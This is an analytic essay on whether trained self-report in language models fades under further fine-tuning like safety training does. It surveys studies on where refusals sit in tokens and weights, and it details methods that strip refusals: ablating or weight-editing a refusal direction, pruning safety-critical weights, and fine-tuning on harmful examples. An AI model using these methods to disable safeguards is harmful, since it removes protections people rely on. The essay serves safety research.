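# Is Trained Introspection in Language Models as Shallow as Safety Training?

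## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and its developers shape what it writes by training it in stages. Safety training is the stage that makes it refuse harmful requests. A newer kind of training makes a model describe itself when asked, by stating what habits it has acquired or what would have changed its answer. Researchers have found that safety training is shallow in several models, meaning that a little more training removes its effects. Nobody yet knows whether training in self-description is shallow in the same way, or whether a model would lose the ability to describe itself before it lost its other abilities.

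Suppose a company trains a customer-support model to describe its own tendencies, checking the descriptions against the model's behaviour until they match. The model correctly reports that it refuses to give out other people's account details and that it tends to agree with customers who sound confident. The company then trains it for six more months on customer conversations unrelated to self-description. When an engineer asks the model whether its tendencies have changed, it answers fluently that they have not.

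The answer may be true. It may also have only the style of a self-report, because six months of other training eroded the ability to answer. Or it may be outdated, a good description of the model as it was six months ago. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introspective Coupling* that this last problem can begin during self-report training itself, because researchers usually take the correct answers from a snapshot of the model. The model's behaviour drifts as training goes on, but it learns to explain the snapshot. The engineer cannot tell which of these has happened from the text of the answer alone.

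Developers face this situation. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) starts with almost the same example, a developer who trains a customer-support model on ordinary dialogue and wonders whether its refusals have weakened. When asked such questions directly, models with no training in self-report named the direction of the change less often than random guessing would have.

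### The argument

The reason to distrust the engineer's model runs as follows.

1. Safety training makes a small change to a model. The change lies mostly in the first tokens of an answer and in a few directions in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
2. That smallness is why further training removes it quickly.
3. Training a model to report on itself makes a change of the same kind.
4. So further training would remove self-report before it removes other abilities.

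No published work appears to make this argument as a whole, and its parts come from separate literatures. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a paper on building in safety during pretraining, covers the first two steps in a single paragraph, which attributes the fragility of safety training to its reliance on the first few output tokens, a small fraction of neurons and a single internal direction. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) supplied the evidence about tokens in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, but they are more careful about cause and call shallowness "likely" a driver of the damage that fine-tuning does. For the third step, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspection Adapters* that a very small added component can get a model to describe habits it learned in training. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to the conclusion in *Fine-Tuned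 LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They show that fine-tuning can damage a model's readiness to admit that it does not know something, but they study the limits of factual knowledge rather than a model's account of its own behaviour.

The engineer's case also differs from most of the experiments in the order of training. Shenoy's and Yoshida's teams fine-tune the models first and attach the self-report component afterwards. Guo's team trains self-explanation alongside other material. In the engineer's case, the self-report training came first and everything else came after it.

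The claim that fine-tuning weakens self-report "before" other abilities needs a comparison. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) shows how much fine-tuning can reduce a model's other abilities. In the setting where factual accuracy suffered most, ordinary training brought Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to 83.5% accuracy on the new task but lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, by 13.9 points. If someone had measured self-report in that run and found a 14-point drop, it would have declined along with truthfulness rather than before it. To show that self-report declines first, an experimenter has to measure it in the same model, at the same training steps, alongside task skills, values (such as refusing harmful requests) and general knowledge.

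Points on different tests are not a common unit, either. A fairer measure is the share of the original gain that remains. If s₀ is the score before the training that produced an ability, s₁ the score just after it, and s(t) the score after t steps of other training, then

R(t) = (s(t) − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀).

Suppose training raises a model's self-report accuracy from 20% to 80% and its coding score from 10% to 30%, and the two later fall to 65% and 20%. Self-report accuracy has dropped by more points than the coding score (15 compared with 10), but it has retained three quarters of its gain from training, while the coding score has retained half.

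Which ability a model loses first may also depend more on the new data than on the abilities themselves. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a small network learned two sets of invented biographies together until it could recall every fact. The researchers then trained it on new biographies that overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the overlapping set barely changed, while recall of the other set collapsed, although its facts demonstrably remained in the network. When the new biographies overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly and steadily. The network had learned the two sets in the same way and equally well, so the size of what it had learned does not explain the difference in recall.

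The argument's other weak point is its analogy between safety training and self-report training. If safety training wears off for some reason other than being small, then the fact that self-report training is also small is not evidence of how long it will last.

There are other possible causes. Some of the training that destroys refusals consists of examples of compliance with harmful requests, which push directly against refusal, while customer conversations contain no comparable push against self-description. That cannot be the full explanation, since harmless data can weaken refusals too. The amount of data may also matter. *Beyond Safe Data* cites a theoretical result by Ji and colleagues that fine-tuning does more damage when the dataset used for alignment is smaller. If that is right, self-report training that used few examples would also be fragile, but for a reason unrelated to tokens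 or directions. The same paragraph of *Beyond Safe Data* notes that backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, have survived supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Backdoors are about as narrow as trained behaviours get, so their survival is a warning against assuming that small changes are short-lived. It does not refute that assumption, because a narrow behaviour may not be small in the weights.

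The claim that self-report training makes a change "of the same kind" faces a further difficulty, because step 1 measures smallness in both tokens and weights, and a change can be small by one measure but not the other. A refusal is recognizable from its opening words ("I cannot"). In the self-reports that Yoshida and colleagues analyzed, the answer opens "I became slightly", and the word that matters, "safer" or "riskier", comes fourth. Longer descriptions spread their content over whole paragraphs. Self-report might therefore be deep in tokens and still small in the weights. However, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the shallowness of safety training to the way the training signal concentrates on early tokens and fades along the answer, and treats this as inherent to training on text one token at a time. If so, self-report training should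 have the same problem.

### The stages of training

A base model is a network that has been pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It does little besides continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on pairs of a prompt x and a desired answer y. For each pair it minimises

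−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

the sum, over the tokens of the answer, of how surprising the model finds each correct token given what precedes it. A correct token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum; at probability 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Training shifts the weights so that the desired answers become less surprising.

Preference training works with two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the stage and computes, for each answer, how far the new model has raised or lowered its log-probability relative to the copy. Call that shift Δ. The loss is

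−log σ(β(Δ_better − Δ_worse)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the new model back. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens. SFT only ever shows the model what to write. DPO also shows it what to avoid, which suits self-report, where the usual failure is a plausible invention.

Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a reward signal scores them. Continued fine-tuning is any further training of the weights after the stage under discussion, on data chosen for another purpose. The company's model goes through six months of this.

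### Measuring a change to a model

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix W takes a list of numbers x, the activations coming from the layer below, and turns it into Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every entry of W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

(W + BA)x.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. With rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.78% of the original. A rank-1 adapter has 8,192, or about 0.05%. In a rank-1 adapter, A measures how far the input points in one direction, and B adds that much of one fixed output direction.

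A low-rank component is a change to W that needs very few such directions. An adapter is low-rank by design, but whether ordinary fine-tuning produces a change that is close to low-rank has to be measured. If a small adapter does a job well, a small change is enough for that job, but other ways of training the same ability could still produce a larger one.

Token depth is how far into an answer training has altered the model's probabilities. Researchers measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the next token:

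D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q).

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and only two first tokens are possible, "I" (the start of "I cannot") and "Sure". The safety-trained model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence of the first model from the second is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the two models may hardly differ, with 0.55 and 0.45 against 0.5 and 0.5, and the divergence is then 0.005. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it depends on their order, so swapping the two models at the first token gives 1.36. Qi and colleagues plotted the divergence at each position to show that the effect of safety training is concentrated at the start of the answer. Guo and colleagues add the same quantity to their training loss to keep a model's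 behaviour near its starting point while the model learns to explain itself.

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. If adding the vector makes the model refuse everything, then that direction in the activations influences refusal. Researchers also use steering vectors to test self-report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors that represented particular concepts and asked Claude models whether they noticed anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied this type of test to checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The base model often reported an injected concept when there was none, and these false alarms fell to nearly zero only after DPO.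 So at least one part of accurate self-report, not reporting a concept when none was injected, can emerge late in training.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a single weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Probes let researchers separate self-knowledge, the information a model holds about itself, from expression, its readiness and ability to state that information. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered facts about an intervention that the model's own reports got wrong. Expression can fail for mundane reasons. For example, Lindsey noticed that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants trained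 against refusals did better.

### Senses of introspection

A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own behaviour, knowledge or internal state, accurate or not. Trained self-report is self-report improved by training the model on examples with known correct answers. Behavioural self-awareness is a model's ability to describe a habit it picked up in training without having been trained to describe it.

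Whether any of this counts as introspection depends on how strictly the word is defined. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a strict standard with two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means that the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a representation that is about another of the model's representations. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule has privileged access and could be very accurate, but it involves no second-order computation. Lindsey similarly requires that a report be more than a direct translation of the state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*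 (2026) concedes that its own trained reports fail this requirement, and that one could call them simply a probe.

On the loosest definition, a model introspects whenever it describes itself correctly, even if it reasons from the same evidence an outsider has. Much of the work on trained self-report requires little more than accuracy. Guo and colleagues require explanations that match the model's own outputs and say they make no claim about metacognitive awareness. Shenoy and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether their method produces introspection in a stricter sense. They also distinguish reports about traits (lasting tendencies) from reports about states (what is happening inside the model at the moment). Lindsey's experiments concern states, but the engineer asked about traits, and results about one don't necessarily apply to the other.

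Privileged access is the condition that matters for the engineer's purposes. The question doesn't include any information about how six months of customer conversations changed the weights, so an answer that reliably tracks the change must use information that another reader of the question wouldn't have. A memorised self-description would have passed every check on the day the company finished the training, and it would read just as well six months later, after the weights had changed.

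## What was found about safety training

Step 1 of the argument contains one claim about tokens and one about weights. The evidence for both comes mostly from small open models such as Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma. Their developers released a base version and a safety-trained version of each, so researchers can run both and see where they differ.

### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The safety-trained version of Llama-2 began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and that of Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found even less variety in a sample of 50 requests. Every refusal by the Llama-2 chat model started with "I", and 96% of the refusals started with "I cannot fulfill".

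Qi's team then tested how much those opening words reduce harmful answers without any safety training. They forced the base models to begin each answer with one of five refusal phrases and then write the rest. Base Llama-2 normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when its answers had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same phrase lowered base Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma had rates of 0% and 2.1% respectively without a forced opening, so this phrase reduced harmful answers about as much as safety training did. Even the least effective of the five phrases lowered base Llama-2's rate to 16.4%.

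This experiment shows that a shortcut exists, but not that safety training produces it. To show that, the team measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base versions of a model at each position in the same harmful answer. After the first few tokens, the two versions predicted the next word similarly. Consistent with this, the Llama-2 chat model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time when given five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given forty.

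The same paper contains the best-known figure on how quickly fine-tuning can undo safety training. The team fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also changed most.

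The final rate is higher than the base model's 68.6%. R, the share of the original safety gain that remains, was about 0.69 after two steps and below zero after four. These values are rough because the rates for the base and chat models come from different experiments. A value below zero means that the harmful examples erased the safety training and also taught the model to comply.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data did less damage. The Llama-2 chat model gave harmful answers 23.4% of the time after training on dialogue summaries, 15.4% after database queries and 3.3% after school mathematics. By the same rough calculation, it kept about 0.67, 0.79 and 0.97 of its safety gain, respectively. Gemma started at 1.8% and did not rise above 2.9% with any of the three datasets. The engineer's customer conversations are closer to these datasets than to the harmful examples, so the six-step figure is a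 poor guide to how they would affect safety training, and an even poorer guide to how they would affect self-report.

### Why training stops there

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model never writes the first token of a harmful answer, the probability of the full answer is zero, even if the model would complete it with certainty once it had begun. If training scores only whole answers, changing anything after the opening therefore would not improve the score.

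Qi and colleagues explain why the usual safety training methods mainly change how an answer begins. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and people don't write answers that start to explain a burglary and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalized for its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what it would have written next.

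Gu and colleagues add another cause of shallow safety training, which is that the training objective in methods such as DPO pulls the model towards a frozen copy of itself. Changing a few opening tokens turns the entire answer into a refusal with little divergence from that copy, while changing every position would cause much more. Refusal phrases also receive a high reward whatever the harmful request, so the model can use the same few openings for all such requests.

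*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation. It starts from the tendency of language models to continue whatever they have begun, which it calls autoregressive consistency. Formally, a model has this property on a set of texts if, for any small ε, there is a position after which it gives every correct next token a probability above 1 − ε.

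The loss in supervised fine-tuning pushes up a correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a base model has just read a harmful request and gives "I", as the start of a refusal, a probability of 0.05. Then 1 − p is 0.95. After "I cannot fulfill your", the same model may already give "request" a probability of 0.9, so 1 − p is only 0.1. The base model learned how refusals continue during pretraining, so training on the later tokens changes it little. Lyu's team prove that, under their assumption, the gradients at late positions are at most of the order of √ε for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. If the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps, the late predictions stay close to the base model's throughout training.

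The proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but in practice they are not. The team measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose steeply over the first positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. The paper calls this a soft version of the assumption and points out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do. But at 0.5 the training signal is still half its maximum, and the theorem's bound is too loose to rule anything out. The measurements support the claim that the signal weakens along the answer, but not that it disappears.

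If models continue whatever they have begun, a harmful passage should make the rest of an answer harmful wherever it appears, which an explanation focused on the opening does not predict. Lyu's team tested this by placing a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal. The chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B went on to give harmful answers more than 75% of the time. Extra training on recovering from a harmful opening helped Llama-2 only partly. Its rate of harmful answers was 3.8% to 20.9% when the passage came at the start and 18.4% to 34.3% when it came in the middle.

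On Lyu's account, the training signal fades only where the base model can already predict what comes next, which narrows the earlier worry that it must also fade along self-reports. After "I became slightly", a base model cannot predict whether "safer" or "riskier" is correct, so the signal should remain strong at the fourth word. None of these studies tested this on self-reports, but it is a reason to expect self-report training to affect words later in an answer than refusal training does.

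### What researchers found in the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched the 7B and 13B Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter to safety and to little else. One of their methods scores each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed the scores separately on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary instructions, then set to zero the weights that ranked high only for refusals.

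Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in this way made the 7B model stop refusing almost entirely. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. The team also split each weight matrix into directions, ordered by how much they contribute to the matrix's output on a given kind of text. A typical matrix in this model has 4,096 directions. After protecting the 96 most important directions for ordinary instructions, the team removed what was left of the top six for safety. The model then failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests under normal use, and its general accuracy was still 0.58.

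Without the protection step, removing the single most important safety direction cut general accuracy to 0.38. Removing the top-scoring safety weights without setting aside those that ordinary instructions also need cut it to about 0.35. Much of what safety depends on is therefore general-purpose. The 3% is only the part of safety that remains after the shared part is set aside, so it doesn't measure how much of the network takes part in a refusal.

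Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at activations instead. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer, which gave them a list of candidate directions. They kept the one that best controlled refusal. Removing it had to stop refusals and leave answers to harmless instructions nearly unchanged, and adding it had to cause refusals.

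If r is the chosen direction, scaled to length 1, then removing it from an activation x means computing

x′ = x − r(rᵀx).

The term rᵀx measures how far x points along r, and the formula subtracts that much of r from x. For example, if r points along the first coordinate, the formula sets the first number in x to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

The team tried this on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The method worked both on models aligned by fine-tuning and on those aligned by preference optimisation. Three Qwen models complied with between 78% and 84% of the harmful requests in a standard test once the direction was removed. Adding the direction made a Gemma model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction from the largest model of each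 family changed scores in general knowledge, science questions and mathematics by at most 1.5 points. TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points for all five models, perhaps because its questions about misinformation and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

The same removal can be made permanent by editing the weights. Each matrix W that writes into the model's activations becomes

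W′ = W − r(rᵀW),

which is a rank-1 change to each matrix. It would be a mistake to conclude that safety training had itself made a rank-1 change. A burglar alarm may have sensors in every room and a single wire running to the siren. Cutting the wire silences the alarm, but the thickness of the wire tells you nothing about how much work it took to install the sensors. Arditi and colleagues found the wire. Their experiment leaves open how many directions the original training changed.

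Removing this direction does not always stop a model from refusing. The Llama-2 models come with a default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which asks for safe and honest answers. With this prompt, the edited 70B model complied with only 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 62.9% without it. Giving the same prompt to two edited Qwen models barely reduced their compliance. Llama-2 apparently has some other route to refusal that the edit leaves intact. The paper cautiously describes its result as an existence proof and adds that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

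### One direction or several

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later searched for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone is the set of directions made by mixing a few basic directions in positive amounts. The researchers drew 256 directions from each cone and tested the effect of removing them. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. This contradicts the claim that refusal has a single direction, but five dimensions is still very few in a space with thousands.

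*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divided refusals into 11 categories, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks a capability, or because the request is unclear. Each category had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, raising both justified and unjustified refusals. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core of features, while other features shape the style of particular kinds. Removing a direction left some components of refusal in place.

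Refusing a request is also separate from recognising that it is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises Zhao and colleagues as finding that harmfulness and refusal have different directions, which appear at different tokens. A model may still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed its refusal. If so, some apparent losses of safety leave the model's recognition of harm intact. Similarly, a model could keep information about its own states but stop reporting it.

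Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the weight half of step 1 in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's to find what training had changed, ordered the directions of this change by size, and asked whether the largest ones are specific to safety.

The researchers fine-tuned the aligned model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples. If safety had its own place in the weights, the harmful examples should have disturbed that place more than the mathematics did, but they did not. For both datasets, the leading directions captured about as large a share of the new change as random directions would have.

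The leading directions did matter in another way, because the part of an update that lay along them had more effect on its own than an equally large part along random directions. This was true of mathematics, where accuracy improved, and of harmful examples, where answers became more harmful. Any change along the leading directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour. The same thing happened with models fine-tuned on safe answers alone, so the result is not just a by-product of the general instruction training that normally comes with alignment.

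The team also tried to use these directions as a filter. They trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then deleted the part of the update that lay along the leading alignment directions. Harmfulness fell no faster than when they deleted random directions, but mathematical accuracy fell faster.

Ponkshe and colleagues' results are compatible with Wei's. Wei and colleagues excluded whatever safety shares with general ability and found a small remainder whose removal breaks refusal, while Ponkshe and colleagues included the shared part and found that it dominates. The conflict over activations may also be smaller than it looks. Ponkshe's team report that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping regions, but simple classifiers on more than half of the attention heads in Wei's model distinguished the two kinds of prompt with over 95% accuracy. Two sets of activations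 can vary along the same directions and still have different averages, and Arditi's method measures the difference between those averages.

The part of step 1 about weights therefore needs rewording. A small edit is enough to switch off refusal in the models tested, but these experiments do not show that safety training changed only a few directions. Ponkshe's results are evidence against the idea that safety training used directions of its own.

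### Which models the findings cover

Several teams have extended the findings beyond the models of 2023 and 2024. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with Arditi's method and checked them by both adding and removing them. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used shallowness as a defence in the same two models. Their models first write a short assessment of what the user wants, then commit to a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct decision. They report that the training had most of its effect on this opening passage, and that changing the decision changes the reply.

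| Study | What it tested | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Differences by token position; fine-tuning | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B |
| Lyu and colleagues | Predictability of later tokens; harmful text within a refusal | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Ma and colleagues | Training focused on an early decision | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B |
| Wei and colleagues | Removing and freezing weights | Llama-2 chat, 7B and 13B |
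| Arditi and colleagues | A single refusal direction | 13 chat models, 1.8B to 72B |
| *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* | Cones of refusal directions | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Whether safety has its own subspace | Five Llama and Qwen 2.5 models, up to 7B |

The evidence about tokens comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters. The evidence about directions comes from models with up to 72 billion parameters, all released by mid-2024. None of these studies examines the internals of the large commercial models of 2026, whose weights are not public. Ma and colleagues say that current models reliably refuse harmful requests made directly but fail far more often when someone spreads a request over several turns. Their claim is about behaviour, so it leaves open whether the safety training of the newest models is still shallow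 in tokens or weights.

### Four meanings of "shallow"

Researchers use the word "shallow" for at least four properties of a trained behaviour:

- Few tokens: training changed the model's predictions mainly near the start of an answer.
- Few weight directions: the behaviour depends on a small part of the weights, or training changed them in only a few directions.
- Quick to undo: a little further training removes the behaviour.
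- Drawn out: training brought out something that the base model could already do, rather than teaching it something new.

People who make the argument about self-report infer the third property from the first two, and often assume the fourth without noticing. We have at least some evidence for all four in the case of refusal in Llama-2-7B, which may be why people treat them as one property, but some can be present without the others.

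Safety training that mainly affects a few tokens can still survive some kinds of further fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that Gemma's safety training was concentrated in the opening tokens, as in Llama-2, yet fine-tuning on summaries, database queries and mathematics hardly affected its refusals. Fine-tuning on harmful examples, however, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 81.6%. When the team retrained Llama-2 so that its safety training reached later tokens, harmful fine-tuning could still undo it, although in several cases it did less damage than before.

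An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows that safety training's reliance on few weight directions is distinct from how quickly it can be undone. If fine-tuning removed safety by overwriting the weights that safety depends on most, freezing those weights should protect it. They fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B chat model on examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, while freezing progressively more weights, starting with those most important to safety.

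| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The figures are the share of harmful requests that the model no longer refused. Freezing helped after ten examples but did almost nothing after a hundred, even with two thirds of the weights fixed. The authors suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around the old mechanism. Easily overwritten sparse weights cannot fully explain why the model stopped refusing so quickly, because those weights were frozen in these runs.

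Results for "ordinary data" also vary widely. In the top row, a hundred harmless examples stopped nearly all refusals, while Qi's team saw much smaller losses in the same model after training on summaries and database queries. Scoring may explain part of the gap, since Wei's team count any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure and Qi's team have a judge look for harmful content. The data may matter too. Alpaca consists of general requests followed by willing answers, which look more like compliance with a harmful request than a database query does. Customer-support conversations are also full of willing answers, so they may well weaken the refusals of the engineer's model, but their effect on its self-descriptions is less clear.

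A change to a model can also involve few weight directions without being limited to a few tokens. For example, the very small component in *Introspection Adapters* produces descriptions that run well past the opening words.

ShallowDefend pulls few tokens apart from drawn out. Ma and colleagues tested their models with the assess-and-decide instructions both before and after training, so it is possible to see how much the instructions achieve on their own. In Qwen3-8B, the average share of safe answers across five tests of multi-turn conversation was 46.1% at the start, 71.8% with the instructions and 93.4% after training as well. The instructions alone account for a little over half of the improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B the three figures were 59.9%, 66.3% and 90.4%, so the instructions account for only about a fifth. Training targeted the same short passage in both models, yet how much of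 the result a prompt could bring out beforehand differed a great deal. (Training may also bring out abilities that a prompt fails to reach, so these fractions are lower limits on what the models could already do.)

The same experiment shows that a change near the start of an answer need not be weak. The trained models were the safest in the comparison, but they also refused more harmless requests. In one test of harmless requests, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% and Qwen's from 7.2% to 26.4%.

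Of the four properties, "drawn out" could most change the outlook for self-report. If training only makes a model readier to state what it already represents about itself, further training might remove that readiness but leave the information in place. If training has to create the information, its loss would be harder to repair. Qi's test with the refusal phrases suggests that we could tell these cases apart by giving the base model the opening of an accurate self-report and seeing whether it can finish it. A model can continue a refusal from its first words alone, but to finish an accurate self-report it also needs a fact about itself that the opening words don't supply.

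## Why a small trained component might be lost first

Step 2 of the argument is that safety training wears off quickly because it is small. Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment counts against one version of this claim, since refusals disappeared even though the weights most important for refusing were frozen. Arithmetic on a single weight matrix gives a more general reason to doubt it.

### A rank-one example

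Suppose a behaviour depends on one component of a layer's 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W. The component has the form uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors with 4,096 entries each. When the layer's input is v, the component adds one unit of output along u, so its strength is 1.

Later training adds an update E to the matrix, which changes the component's strength by uᵀEv. The usual measure of an update's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If E is random and has norm 2, each of its 4,096² entries has a typical size of 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. uᵀEv has the same typical size, because a random matrix has the same statistics in every direction. The component's strength therefore goes from 1 to about 0.9995 or 1.0005.

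An aimed update can be far smaller than a random one and have the same effect. Subtracting uvᵀ, an update of norm 1, erases the component, and an aimed update of norm 2 would reverse its strength from 1 to −1. A random update would need a norm of about 4,096 to change the strength by 1.

An update changes the component by the update's norm multiplied by its overlap with uvᵀ. The overlap is 1 if the whole update lies along the component and about 1/4,096 if the update is random. At norm 2, an overlap of 0.1 in the opposite direction removes a fifth of the component, and 0.5 removes all of it. Low rank makes the component easy to remove deliberately, as Arditi and colleagues' edit showed for refusal, but it doesn't make accidental removal likely.

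Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. If a behaviour is sensitive to d directions out of n in the weights, a random update puts about d/n of its squared length into those directions. (With d = 1 and n = 4,096², the square root of d/n is the 1/4,096 above.) When the behaviour is equally sensitive to each direction, the expected damage grows with d. So if later training were random, a behaviour that depended on one direction would outlast one that depended on a thousand, which is the reverse of step 2.

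### Why real updates are different

Springer's team offer the theorem as a baseline and do not believe that fine-tuning works this way. They point out that harmless data can weaken refusals within a few steps, which random updates would almost never do. A real update follows the gradient of a particular task, so it may overlap with the sensitive directions from the start. It can also start with no overlap and develop some as training continues.

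An example with two weights shows how. Let weight a help with the new task, let weight b control refusal, and let the new task's loss be −a − cab, with both weights starting at zero. At first, training raises a and leaves b unchanged. Once a is above zero, raising b also lowers the loss, so b starts to change too. After training for time t, a is about t and b is about ct²/2. If the damage to refusal is λb²/2, it is then about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about sixteen.

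Springer and colleagues prove the same fourth-power growth for the early part of training in large networks, provided that the new task is coupled to the sensitive directions (the c in the example). The damage is therefore inevitable, as they call it, only where this coupling exists. They did not measure the coupling because that would take too much computation. Instead, they fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how far each finished update lay along the directions to which safe answers were most sensitive. In ordinary fine-tuning, this overlap was higher for most of the datasets that made the models more harmful, but with LoRA adapters it did not clearly separate the datasets.

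The theorem covers any skill with reference answers, so it applies to arithmetic as much as to refusal or self-report. To conclude that self-report is lost first, someone would have to show that its directions are more sensitive than those of other abilities, or more strongly coupled to the new task.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (October 2026) compares targeted and random changes to OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Fine-tuning on new facts had lowered the model's recall of old ones. When the researchers removed the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix, most of the lost recall came back. Removing a random rank-one matrix of the same norm made no difference.

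Other evidence fits the example less well. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks each and split every update into a few strong directions and a large remainder that looked statistically like noise. Fine-tuning sometimes severely damaged other abilities. After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on a test of school mathematics. Deleting the remainder recovered about 81% of the lost scores on average. It also restored some refusals. Llama-3.2-3B initially refused 88.0% of harmful requests, then 75.5% after training on a test of pronoun resolution and 84.0% after the remainder was deleted.

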